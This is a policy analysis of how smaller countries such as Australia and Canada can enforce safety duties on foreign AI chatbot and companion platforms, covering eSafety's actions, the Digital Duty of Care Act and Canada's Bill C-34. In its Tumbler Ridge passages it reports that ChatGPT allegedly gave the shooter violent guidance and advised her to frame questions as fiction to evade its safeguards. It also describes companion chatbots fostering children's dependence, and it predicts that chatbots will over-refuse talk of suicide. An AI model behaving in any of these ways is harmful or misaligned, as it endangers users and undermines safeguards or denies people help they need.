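# How Smaller Countries Can Enforce Safety Duties on Foreign AI Consumer Platforms

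## What does it take to enforce a safety duty on a company based abroad?

Many governments now place safety duties on online services, meaning legal obligations to prevent or reduce harm to users. A safety duty covers how a whole service works, unlike an order to take down one post. The chatbots, companion apps and social networks used in Australia and Canada belong mainly to companies in the United States and China, whose staff, servers and money are beyond the reach of local authorities. Enforcement is hardest against AI consumer platforms, the online services that generate text, images or conversation for the public, because even a very small firm can offer one worldwide.

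Nomi, for example, is a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, with a backstory, appearance and preferences chosen by the user. The American company Glimpse.AI runs it with seven staff, none of them assigned mainly to safety, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. In mid-2025 Nomi had no robust age check and did not point users to help when they wrote about self-harm. In a 2026 eSafety survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 0.3% had used it. That would be about 7,500 children nationally, though the estimate rests on perhaps six respondents. A firm of seven is unlikely to have an office or a bank account in Australia. If Glimpse.AI has neither and breaks an Australian safety rule, the authorities would need a duty that covers the service, a law that applies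 to the provider, a way to serve papers abroad, access to evidence held abroad and proof of the breach. They would then have to get the company to comply or pay a penalty.

### From a written duty to a proven breach

A regulator can enforce an online safety law against a chatbot only if the chatbot falls into a category the law covers. According to eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025), sent to a company whose name the regulator withheld, eSafety had to satisfy itself of three things before it could find a breach: that the company provided the services, that they were "designated internet services" under the Online Safety Act, and that each was a "high impact" generative AI service under the relevant industry standard. A rule aimed at illegal or sexual material may miss a chatbot whose main danger is that a child comes to depend on it. Australia's lower house tried to close that gap in 2026 with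 an amendment from the independent MP Kate Chaney, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment extended the Digital Duty of Care Bill's definition of harm to chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence.

Canada has been stuck at this first stage. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems repeatedly flagged the ChatGPT conversations of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months later. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* cites the case to argue that American companies were making such decisions alone, with no Canadian regulator able to examine them. Bill C-34 would create such a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission.

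Writing a law that applies to foreign companies is comparatively easy. Section 23 of Australia's Online Safety Act says the Act applies to acts and omissions outside the country, although courts use their own tests to decide how far such a clause reaches.

Delivering legal papers to a foreign company can go wrong in ordinary ways. In February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter Inc a notice with answers due on 29 March. On 15 March Twitter merged into X Corp and ceased to exist, and X Corp went to court to argue that it owed no answer. It lost in the Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2024), but the dispute delayed the regulator. In April 2024 eSafety used X's legal-request portal to ask for the removal of footage of a stabbing, and received ticket numbers but no further reply. When eSafety went to court six days later, the barrister who appeared for X by video link had no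 formal instructions and had only just received the material. X is a large company with Australian lawyers on call, but a small firm may offer only a contact form. The usual formal channel for court papers, the Hague Service Convention of 1965, runs through an authority in the recipient's own country.

Gathering evidence is harder still. An investigator in Sydney can open a test account, see whether the service checks ages and record what the chatbot writes, but cannot see which models the service uses, what its filters catch or how many people review complaints. eSafety learned that Nomi has seven staff from the company's reply to a transparency notice. eSafety describes these notices as enforceable and backed by civil penalties, which are fines that do not require a criminal conviction. Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety* put the maximum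 penalty for the companion chatbots at A$825,000 a day. Even a cooperative reply can leave gaps. Chub AI, another companion service, told eSafety that it had no error rates for any of its safety tools, and Nomi had stopped recording some of its error rates.

Then the regulator has to prove its case. For the larger penalties eSafety must apply to a court, and under the industry codes it normally first issues a direction to comply. Many duties depend on what is "reasonable", which gives a well-funded provider plenty to dispute. In the stabbing case, X Corp geo-blocked 65 posts, hiding them from users with Australian internet addresses. eSafety replied that Australians using a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location, could still watch the video. The two sides agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed on whether there had been a breach.

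### Legal reach and power to compel

A regulator may have a good case against a foreign provider and still have no means of acting on it, because legal reach doesn't guarantee the power to compel. Legal reach, which lawyers call prescriptive jurisdiction, is whether a country's law applies to a provider's conduct, while power to compel, or enforcement jurisdiction, is whether the country can force the provider to obey or pay. Criminal Law Notebook's *Jurisdiction of the Courts*, a Canadian legal reference, defines prescriptive jurisdiction as the authority to make binding rules and enforcement jurisdiction as the authority to "use coercive means to ensure that rules are followed".

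A country may make rules about conduct abroad that harms people at home, and several countries can regulate the same conduct at once. But international law has long barred a state from using its coercive power on another state's territory unless some rule or the other state permits it. The leading Canadian authority, the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Hape* (2007), concerned Canadian police who searched a suspected money launderer's offices in Turks and Caicos. They could enter because a local detective superintendent agreed to help and kept them under his authority. The majority reasoned that Canadian law cannot be enforced on foreign soil without the other state's consent, and so held that Canada's constitutional limits on searches did not apply there. TheCourt.ca's *The Charter's Unstated Territorial Limits* (2007) criticized that conclusion because the trial was in Canada and the conduct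 at issue was that of Canadian officers, but its own alternative still depended on local cooperation. The same rule stops an Australian regulator from sending inspectors into a chatbot company's office in California or taking money from its American bank.

A country's safety law can apply to a foreign company even when its courts cannot make the company comply with a particular order. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), which concerned posts of a stabbing video, Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that X Corp could breach the Online Safety Act through a failure that occurred entirely overseas. However, he refused to extend an interim order that hid the posts from every user in the world, mainly because he thought the Act did not require that much. Experts on US law for both sides also agreed that an American court would not enforce such an order, and he remarked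 that courts "rightly hesitate to make orders that cannot be enforced". Their evidence was about a worldwide takedown of lawful American speech, so it does not settle how a US court would treat an unpaid fine or an order limited to Australian users.

A state can always act within its own borders. The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu wrote that governments, with few exceptions, control offshore internet communications "only by controlling local intermediaries, local assets, and local persons". An intermediary here is a company through which users find, reach or pay for a service. The internet law scholar Dan Jerker B. Svantesson would remove the word "only", because he considers a government's power to take away a provider's local market considerable. The government can forbid the company to trade there, make debts owed to it uncollectable, or forbid residents to deal with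 it. He calls these "market destroying measures" and regards them as more proportionate than orders with worldwide effect, since a company that cannot accept the rules loses only that country's market. His argument is persuasive, but the strength of the threat depends on how much the company would mind losing that market.

### What makes a country "smaller"

That dependence is why smaller countries should be treated separately. "Smaller" here refers to bargaining position, meaning that a country provides a modest share of a platform's revenue and is home to few of the leading providers. Australia has about 28 million people and Canada a little over 41 million, together roughly a fifth of the population of the United States. Brazil has over 200 million people but can be in the same position towards an American chatbot company, because the company's directors, engineers and bank accounts are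 outside Brazil.

Many people in a country can use an AI service even if the country is a small market for the company. From its survey, eSafety estimates that about 2 million Australian children aged 10 to 17, or 79%, have used an AI assistant or companion, and that about 200,000 have used a companion. Character.AI, the most popular companion service, had reached 5% of the age group, or about 125,000 children. That is a serious number for a regulator but a small one for a company with users all over the world, and many of those children have probably never paid anything. Comparable figures for Canada are hard to find, partly because companies seldom publish them by country. Meta's accounts, for example, have long grouped Canada with the United States.

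### Comply, contest, ignore or leave

A provider that hears from a foreign regulator has four courses open to it.

Providers are most likely to comply when the change costs little or can be confined to one country. Character.AI brought in age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function from its under-18 service there. Chai, a smaller rival, stopped offering free access in Australia, although paying users can still chat. Providers may also do less than the regulator wants. *Global content orders* (2024), a legal analysis of the stabbing case, records that Meta removed the footage when eSafety ordered it to, while X Corp offered its geo-block.

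A company needs money and a reason to care about the outcome to contest the matter in court. X Corp had both, and it also had a public position on free speech to defend. It lost over the merger and won over the worldwide order. For a company of seven people, a Federal Court case against a government would probably cost more than its Australian customers are worth.

A foreign provider can safely ignore a regulator's letter only if it has no assets or staff in the country, and only while local companies keep bringing it users. In 2026 the Australian regulator eSafety wrote to the Argentina-based provider of a popular nudify service, a site that uses AI to make fake nude images of real people, and got no reply. eSafety (2026) reported that the site was drawing nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month when the regulator gave the provider 14 days to protect children or face penalties of up to A$49.5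 million.

A company has reason to leave a country when following its rules would cost more than the company earns there. Chub AI geo-blocked Australia on 1 October 2025, two weeks before eSafety's formal notice, so earlier contact with the regulator or the approach of new rules may have mattered more than the notice. Before the block, it had shown Australians who searched for some companions a message that ended "Please use a VPN". Services that leave can also return. Three nudify services that withdrew from Australia after eSafety acted in late 2025 later relaunched under a new owner, with mandatory age checks.

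Some rough algebra explains the pattern. Let V be the national market's value to the provider, C the cost of obeying, F the fine, p the chance that the country can collect it, and b the chance that the country cuts the service off. Obeying costs C, leaving costs V, and ignoring the regulator costs about pF + bV. If the provider has nothing in the country to seize and no foreign court will help, p is close to zero and the fine adds almost nothing to that cost, however large it is. That leaves bV, which can never exceed V. The provider will then obey only if obeying costs less than the market is worth and it believes the country would really cut it off.

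Larger fines therefore matter most for companies that already have something to lose locally. On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which covers AI chatbots. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), amendments raised the maximum penalty from the A$109 million the government had proposed to 5% of a company's global revenue. If Australia supplied 2% of a company's revenue, one maximum fine would equal two and a half years of its Australian sales. A company with a Sydney office would have to take that seriously, but might also consider closing the office. The algebra leaves out motives that are hard to quantify, such as reputation, a wish to stay on good terms with app stores and investors, or the expectation that larger countries will soon make the same demands. These motives may have contributed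 to Chub AI's exit, since staying silent would have made more financial sense.

### The tools

Australia has recently added new tools. The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (September 2026) would have let eSafety order app stores to remove nudify apps and search engines to remove links to them. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that powers to issue removal and blocking notices against such services are now in effect. The new Act also gives Australians new powers to pursue damages, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The table covers these and the other main tools in use or under discussion in mid-sized countries.

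| Tool | Whom it acts on | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency notice | Provider | Penalties for not answering; publication of the answers |
| Formal warning or direction to comply | Provider | A civil penalty if the breach continues |
| Civil penalty | Provider | Loss of money |
| Court injunction | Provider | Punishment for contempt of court |
| Enforceable undertaking (a written promise to the regulator) | Provider | Court action if the provider breaks the promise |
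| Consumer and privacy law | Provider | Fines, refunds, limits on the use of personal data |
| Damages claim | Provider | Compensation to users |
| Duty to appoint a local representative | Provider, and the person or firm it appoints | Sanctions for having nobody in the country to answer for the service |
| Delisting notice | App stores and search engines | Penalties for the intermediary; fewer users for the provider |
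| Service blocking | Local internet providers and app stores | Loss of the national market |
| Joint action by regulators | Provider, in several countries at once | The same demand in more than one market |

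## What must AI chatbots do under Australian online safety law?

Australia's rules for AI chatbots come from one statute, the Online Safety Act 2021. As of December 2026, chatbots available to Australians must follow detailed codes, mostly meant to keep pornography, violence and self-harm material away from children. The Digital Duty of Care Act, passed on 25 November 2026, rewrites the statute and replaces the codes with a general duty of care, which should take effect toward the end of 2027.

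### The rules in force now

The weakest part of the current regime is the Basic Online Safety Expectations, in which the communications minister sets out how the government expects providers to keep users safe. Since 2024 they have covered generative AI, and say providers should take reasonable steps to build safety into the design and running of AI features. A provider that falls short breaks no law, and *Digital duty of care* (2026), a note by the law firm Mallesons, describes the Expectations as non-binding. eSafety can compel a provider to report on how it meets them, through transparency notices like the one it sent Nomi. But if a company truthfully reports that it has no age check, the Expectations don't let eSafety order it to add one.

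Industry codes and standards are binding. Industry associations write a code for each type of service, and eSafety registers it if it protects users well enough. If it does not, eSafety can write its own standard. A chatbot's obligations therefore depend on which type of service it is. Most stand-alone chatbots are designated internet services, a catch-all for websites and apps that are not social networks or messaging services. A chatbot built into a social network usually comes under the rules for social media. The standard for designated internet services, in force since December 2024, covers the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorism.

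Another group of codes covers age-restricted material, which adults may lawfully see but children should not: pornography, high-impact violence, and content about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. These codes have applied to chatbots since 9 March 2026. For most chatbots the key provision is clause 10.1 of the designated internet services code. In outline, it requires a provider whose AI can generate this material to check that a user is an adult before giving access to it. Having users tick a box to declare that they are 18 is not enough, but an identity document or an age estimate from a face scan may be. A provider that reliably stops its chatbot from producing the material should not need to check ages under this clause.

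Compliance with clause 10.1 is fairly easy to check from Sydney, because a test account shows whether the chatbot writes pornography and whether it asked for proof of age first. But the clause doesn't cover a chatbot that avoids restricted topics and still encourages a thirteen-year-old to spend every evening with it. Australia's under-16 account rule, which applies to social media, doesn't cover this either.

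eSafety's sanctions rise in steps. A formal warning costs the provider nothing but puts the breach on record. After that eSafety can issue an infringement notice (a fixed fine that the provider can pay or contest), accept an enforceable undertaking, or ask the Federal Court for an injunction or a civil penalty. If a provider keeps breaking the rules and its service becomes a serious danger to the community, the court can order it to stop providing the service. Codes and standards differ in one practical way. A provider that breaches a standard is exposed to a penalty at once, whereas a provider that breaches a code becomes liable only if eSafety directs it to comply and it disobeys. A company that ignores clause 10.1 therefore gets one chance to fix the problem.

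Australian statutes set maximum fines in penalty units, each worth A$364 according to the law firm Lander & Rogers, and a court can fine a company up to five times the maximum for a person. The maximum for ignoring a transparency notice is 500 units, or A$910,000 for a company, and it can apply again for each day the company fails to respond. The maximum for disobeying a direction under a code, or breaching a standard, is 30,000 units, or A$54.6 million for a company. The more familiar figures of A$825,000 and A$49.5 million are based on an older unit value of A$330.

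### The digital duty of care

The government published a draft in September 2026 and introduced the bill in October. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 October, and a Senate committee examined it in November. No party holds a majority in the Senate, so on 24 November the government made a deal with the Greens, a minor party to its left. The next day the Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House gave final approval by 97 to 43, ABC News reported. The bill changed before it became final, so the September draft shows the law's structure but not its final wording.

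The draft applied the duty to online services including social networks, messaging services, search engines, app stores, designated internet services, and services that let users generate material with AI and share it through one of the other listed services. A companion chatbot fits that last category poorly because its conversations are usually private, but it would still count as a designated internet service. The law as passed explicitly covers AI chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

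The draft placed the duty on whoever provided a service and on whoever was in a position to control it day to day. That wording could cover both the company named in an app's terms of use and a parent company that runs the app from another country. The minister could exempt services that posed little risk to Australians or had very few Australian users. Even a high-risk companion app could therefore qualify if it had only a few thousand Australian users, although the minister would not have to exempt it.

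A responsible person must ensure "so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". In the draft, that meant protecting everyone in Australia from seriously harmful material and conduct, such as encouragement of suicide, sexual exploitation of children or instructions for crime. The draft also protected children from pornography, encouragement of disordered eating, bullying, and anything else that could seriously harm a child. Harm could come from conduct "whether or not engaged in or experienced by a user". That phrase matters for chatbots because the conduct at issue is often the chatbot's own rather than another person's.

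The draft took its definition of "reasonably practicable" almost word for word from Australia's workplace safety law. It told providers and courts to weigh:

- how likely the harm is and how bad it could be;
- what the provider knows, or ought to know, about the risk and ways to reduce it;
- whether suitable ways to reduce it are available;
- after all that, what those measures cost and how far they intrude on privacy, including whether either is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

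Suppose a companion app has no age check, and its chatbot sometimes plays along when a user talks about suicide. The possible harm is death, and the provider could hardly deny knowing about the risk after eSafety published its findings on companion apps. Age checks are on the market, and at least one larger rival has adopted them. The provider's remaining arguments against adding them are cost and privacy. A seven-person firm might show that identity checks would take a large share of its revenue, but under this wording it would have to show that the cost was out of proportion to the risk, which is much harder. The privacy argument is stronger because a face scan or passport upload affects every adult user.

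The wording changed after September. The bill that the Senate committee examined put cost and privacy in a new section 26A, and the committee's report separately discusses whether the standard in section 26 was clear enough. Australian courts have applied the concept to factories and building sites for years, but never to a conversation.

The law also requires paperwork, which may be its most useful feature against a company abroad. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that platforms must write a risk assessment every year and address major design changes that create new harms. The draft also required a provider to keep each assessment for at least six years and give it to eSafety within 30 days of a request. Under the draft, failing to carry out the assessment was itself a breach of the duty, and it is much easier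 to prove that a foreign company produced no document than to prove what goes on inside it.

Smalley writes that platforms must strengthen protection for under-18s against pornography, suicide and eating disorders, and that users will have to prove their age to see pornography. The draft also required services to shield children from harms linked to design features. It listed recommendation systems, endless feeds, view and follower counts, expiring posts, and features that work only with an account, all of which are features of social media. A companion chatbot keeps its users by remembering what they said, flattering them and sending messages saying it misses them, none of which is on the list. The list was not exhaustive, so eSafety could argue that these features count too, but a provider could dispute this.

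### Simulated intimacy and a child's dependence

Kate Chaney's amendment, the part of the law written specifically for chatbots, adds to the listed harms material or conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and encourages "a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), drawing on the *Guardian*, says the government acted after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of children who see a chatbot as their best friend. It also points out that the text is narrower than headlines about a ban on emotional intimacy suggest. A chatbot can be affectionate with a child so long as it does not also foster dependence. Telecompaper notes that the amendment does not bar children from using chatbots.

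eSafety would have to prove each part of that definition. Simulated intimacy is easy to show, because a test account will record a chatbot telling a supposed fourteen-year-old that it loves them. Encouraging dependence is harder, although some practices come close to proving it on their own, such as a chatbot that pleads with a child not to log off. The words "in place of human relationships" are the hardest. A provider will say that its chatbot adds to a child's friendships, or helps a shy child practice for them, and the long-term research that could settle the matter is thin. If courts require proof that particular children gave up friends, the amendment will rarely catch anyone. If they accept that a chatbot's design tends to have that effect, a company's own engagement targets and test results become the best evidence, which makes access to its internal documents important.

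A rule about emotional dependence may in practice work as an age limit, because providers have the simpler option of keeping children off companion services altogether. They would then need age checks good enough to show that they had taken every reasonably practicable step.

### Penalties and the right to sue

Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* reported an original maximum penalty of A$109.2 million, which equals 60,000 penalty units with the fivefold multiplier for companies. The Greens secured a maximum of 5% of global revenue, which exceeds that sum only for companies earning more than about A$2.2 billion a year, so the change matters for the largest platforms. Presumably the higher of the two applies. A 5% maximum alone would limit the fine for a small companion app earning A$20 million to A$1 million.

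The draft also let eSafety penalize a breach of the duty without first issuing a direction, which the codes require. eSafety could instead order a provider to take specific steps, with the same maximum penalty for refusing, or issue infringement notices of A$218,400 for each alleged breach. For most small providers the infringement notice is probably the more realistic threat, since a court case can take years.

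Individuals will be able to sue as well once the duty takes effect. *Digital duty of care laws*, by the legal journalist Taylor (2026), describes a right to claim damages when a platform fails in its duty, and a clearer path to compensation for recognised psychological harm from addictive features or harmful content. In Australian law, "recognised" usually means a diagnosable psychiatric illness, so distress, loneliness or a lost school year would not be enough.

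A claimant must also connect the illness to the breach. In ordinary negligence cases in New South Wales, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it is appropriate to hold the defendant responsible. If courts read the new right in a similar way, causation will be the main point of dispute. Teenagers who become ill after months with a companion app often had troubles before they found it, and may have turned to it because of them. Claimants in chatbot cases have one advantage over those in cases about social media feeds, because the conversation log records exactly what the service told the user and when.

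Time limits could matter almost as much, because this kind of harm builds slowly. In New South Wales, people generally have three years to sue for personal injury, counted from when they knew, or should have known, that they had a serious injury and who was at fault. Special rules apply to children. For harm from a chatbot, the three years might start at diagnosis rather than at the first conversation. A final deadline counted from the harmful act would be a bigger obstacle for people whose illness emerged in adulthood.

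Few people will sue alone, since Australian courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's costs. Group claims with outside funding are more likely, and funders prefer defendants who can pay. People will therefore probably sue OpenAI or Meta before they sue a seven-person company, whose users might win a judgment but collect nothing.

### When the codes end

The September draft set the duty to begin 12 months after royal assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. On that timetable it starts in late November or early December 2027. Until then, clause 10.1 and the other codes stay in force. Mallesons says the new regime will then replace the codes, the standards and the Expectations. The draft also replaced transparency notices with formal transparency reports, and allowed eSafety to publish guidelines on how to meet the duty.

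This has mixed effects on enforcement abroad. Under clause 10.1, eSafety has to show that a chatbot generated restricted material without an age check. Under a general duty, it may have to show that a check was reasonably practicable for that company at that time, which is harder to prove. The age requirement for pornography keeps some of the earlier clarity. Much will depend on eSafety's guidelines, because a court is more likely to think a step was reasonable if the regulator described it in advance. But the general duty covers harms that nobody foresaw when the codes were written, and chatbots have often produced such harms.

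### Objections from both directions

The conservative Coalition voted against the law. Its leading party, the Liberal Party of Australia, said in *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* that the draft had inadequate safeguards for free speech and journalism and left too much power with the communications minister. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the final bill "a blank check for political censorship". In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, a submission from a Washington think tank, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argued that the definitions were too broad to comply with, the enforcement powers threatened encryption and a private right to sue would bring frivolous cases. The US ambassador also objected.

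The draft's text partly supports the objection that its harms are vague. It treated material as harmful to children if it encouraged "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality", which reasonable people could apply very differently. The minister could also add categories by regulation, after taking advice from eSafety, though either house of Parliament can normally strike down such a regulation. A provider deciding in 2027 what its chatbot may say to a fifteen-year-old will therefore not have a fixed list of harmful material.

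Vague duties also give providers a reason to block too much, because they risk fines for what they let through but usually not for what they refuse. Chatbots would probably refuse to discuss suicide or eating disorders, even with a teenager who wants help. The draft exempted "lawful communications occurring in private solely between consenting adults", but a chatbot is not an adult, so that exemption probably does not cover an adult's conversation with one. By the time the bill reached the Senate committee, it also had a category of excluded material, under which the committee's report discusses public health, harm reduction, public interest and religious material. Exclusions for health and harm-reduction material are a better answer to over-blocking than the exemption for private communications, provided they are clear enough for providers to rely on.

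In the government's main reply, Albanese told Parliament that the law protects children "by placing the onus on the tech platforms", and argued that dangers nobody foresaw in the early digital era are now easy to recognize and can be fixed. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* records that an independent review of the Online Safety Act favored requirements scaled to a service's reach and risk. The review also expected a duty of care to bring Australia closer to major overseas regimes and so reduce costs for international services. This is a strong argument for a smaller country, because a company that already assesses risks for Britain or the European Union needs to spend little more to satisfy Australia and so has less reason to leave.

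Other critics think the duty is too narrow, and for chatbots their case is stronger. The amendment on dependence protects only children, so a lonely adult who gives up friends and work for a companion app is not covered unless the chatbot also produces something seriously harmful. The named design features come from social media, and the exemption power could excuse the small providers with the fewest safeguards. The Senate committee's report discusses proposals to expand protection against harmful design features, as well as the different standards for children and adults. The government would presumably answer that adults may choose their own companions. That is reasonable up to a point, but a product can be designed to make the choice harder to reverse.

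Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. By then the duty may have been in force for only a few months, too short for a contested penalty case to reach judgment. A foreign provider could therefore do the minimum and wait for repeal. Repeal could also leave Australia with less protection than it has today, because the codes will no longer be in force unless a new government brings them back.

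## What would Canada's Safe Social Media Act require of AI chatbots?

Canada has no online safety law that covers AI chatbots. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would cover them, but it had not passed as of December 2026. The government introduced it on 10 June, and the House of Commons heritage committee scheduled hearings from mid-November. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority in the House, so the bill will probably pass. It still needs a final House vote, Senate approval and cabinet orders to bring its provisions into force.

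The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would then need time to start work. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) describes a House debate in which a Conservative MP said the government had estimated it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the commission's members and issue rules. If the bill passed in mid-2027, chatbot companies might not face a working regulator until the second half of 2028.

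An earlier bill, C-63 (the Online Harms Act), dealt with social media and would also have amended the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act, according to its full title in the Department of Justice's *Bill C-63* (2024). CKOM reported that the bill had not become law when the 2025 election was called. C-34 also covers chatbots and does not amend those two statutes.

### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to cover chatbots

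On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, five of them students at the town's secondary school, and then shot herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June but had not told the police.

Later that month Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Ministers said they would legislate if the company did not change its practices, The Logic reported. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI wrote to Solomon that under its new rules it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. On 4 March Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Solomon said Altman agreed to apply the new standards to cases the company had flagged in the past, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says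 Solomon*. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

Ottawa got these promises within a month and without a new law, probably because OpenAI had a reputation to protect and wanted to shape the legislation. But the promises have no legal force, and by October OpenAI was in court contesting a provincial privacy order for documents about the case, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), a report by the news agency The Canadian Press.

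The shooting also changed what the planned bill would cover. On 26 February the government recalled its panel of 12 online safety advisers and asked them about the "emerging risks" of chatbots (Patriquin, 2026). One of them, the law professor Emily Laidlaw, told the press she did not see how Ottawa could bring back the bill without addressing chatbots. Another reason for the change was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used in January to make millions of sexualized images of women and children without consent. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy cited both Grok and the Tumbler Ridge shooting in its brief to ministers. In June the heritage committee also recommended covering chatbots, according to *The Wrong Ban* (Geist, 2026).

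C-34 would not oblige a chatbot company to call the police. The Commission would have to publish guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. Companies would have to disclose their criteria for reporting and the number of reports they made. Within three years of that part of the law taking effect, the minister would have to start a review, which must recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. A strict duty could lead companies to protect themselves by sending the police large numbers of private conversations. Unless reporting becomes compulsory, though, companies would still decide for themselves in cases like the one OpenAI faced in June 2025. The bill also requires social networks to keep for a year any violent content they take down, but has no matching rule for chatbot conversations.

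British Columbia wanted criminal liability instead. In September the American magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had described to Van Rootselaar how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her to present her questions as fiction to get past its safeguards. The province's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code. The federal justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law already applied to technology companies, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), another Canadian Press report. Robert Diab, a law professor, told the news agency that C-34 would make such cases easier to argue because it sets out what AI companies must do. Unlike the new Australian law, C-34 gives users no right to sue for a breach.

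### Which chatbots the bill covers

Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a "chatbot service" is an AI system that meets all five of these conditions:

- it communicates over the internet;
- the public in Canada can reach it through a website or app;
- it holds a conversation, with adaptive and human-like answers;
- it can simulate a lasting human-like relationship over several exchanges or sessions, such as friendship, intimacy or therapy;
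- its developer or operator has not fully scripted what it writes.

The fourth condition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker intended. ChatGPT is sold as a general assistant, but people use it as a friend or a therapist, so it very likely qualifies. A bank's scripted help bot does not qualify. A tool that answers one question at a time and remembers nothing might also fall outside the definition, and a workplace assistant closed to the public would. Cabinet could exclude systems that serve only a purpose it names, which might include customer service or tutoring. A nudify service that works without conversation would fall outside the definition, and the Commission could regulate it only if cabinet created a separate category of online services for it.

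A company's nationality does not matter as long as people in Canada can use its chatbot. But meeting the definition does not by itself impose any duties. Under section 7, a chatbot becomes a regulated service if it has at least as many users as a threshold that cabinet will set, or if it has fewer but cabinet designates it because it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. Cabinet could designate a small companion app such as Nomi. Both routes depend on the threshold, so the bill regulates no chatbot until cabinet sets one. The bill does not specify whether the count covers users in Canada or worldwide.

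### What a regulated chatbot would have to do

Section 49 requires the company that operates the chatbot, which the bill calls the operator, to take adequate measures against the risk that it will communicate harmful content. The bill lists seven kinds:

- intimate images shared without consent, including realistic fakes;
- sexual abuse material involving children;
- content that pushes a child toward self-harm, suicide or disordered eating;
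- content used to bully a child;
- content that foments hatred;
- content that incites violence;
- terrorist or violent extremist content.

Section 51 is more specific. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them reach a person. An investigator could test this from Ottawa with a single account, which makes it one of the easiest duties in the bill to check. It is also blunt, since an adult who mentions old suicidal thoughts while talking about something else might find the conversation cut short. And a user who presents a plan as a short story, as ChatGPT allegedly advised Van Rootselaar to do, has not clearly expressed an intention, so the duty might not apply.

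Section 53 requires the operator to reduce the risk that its chatbot will pose as a human, give advice while posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, or encourage self-harm, suicide or serious violence. The operator must also guard against "manipulative engagement techniques" that foster an emotional attachment in a way that may lead the user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality. This rule is broader than Australia's amendment on emotional dependence because it protects adults as well as children and requires only that the user *may* be encouraged to withdraw. The Commission would still have to show that a technique was manipulative, and a chatbot's warmth or good memory may not be enough.

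Protection for children depends heavily on rules that do not exist yet, because the Commission would decide which design features, such as parental controls, chatbots must have. The bill requires age checks for pornography but defines pornography as visual material, so an erotic text conversation with a teenager would not trigger them. Sexual role-play about a child would probably count as harmful content under section 49. Australia's codes go further on pornography, because they cover pornographic text that a chatbot writes.

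Every operator of a regulated chatbot would also have to offer a way to flag problems, name a contact person for users and submit a digital safety plan to the Commission. The plan must set out the operator's assessment of the risks, its measures against them, evidence of how well those measures work, and the staff and other resources it devotes to them. It must also summarize any research the company has done on harm from its chatbot or its design. Operators must publish the plan but may leave out trade secrets and confidential business information. The plan could be the main source of evidence for a regulator with no access to a company's offices. Accredited researchers could ask the Commission to order access to the data behind it.

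### The Commission's powers

The Commission could summon witnesses and demand documents with the same powers as a superior court. Its inspectors could enter premises with a warrant, and remote access to a computer would count as entry. They could also require anyone to hand over a document the inspectors need.

If the Commission had reasonable grounds to believe that an operator was breaking the law, it could order the operator to take or stop any action as needed to comply. Filing a certified copy of the order with the Federal Court would make it an order of that court, so disobeying it could be contempt.

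The Commission could also impose an administrative penalty without a trial. An official serves a notice of violation on the operator, which can pay, contest the notice before the Commission, or offer an undertaking. An undertaking ends the case and may include a payment. If the operator does none of these in time, the law treats it as having committed the violation. Each day a breach continues counts as a separate violation.

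An operator can also be prosecuted if it disobeys an order, breaks an undertaking, or obstructs or misleads the Commission, but not for a breach of duty alone. The table shows the maximum penalties for companies, each of which is a fixed sum or a share of gross global revenue, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|
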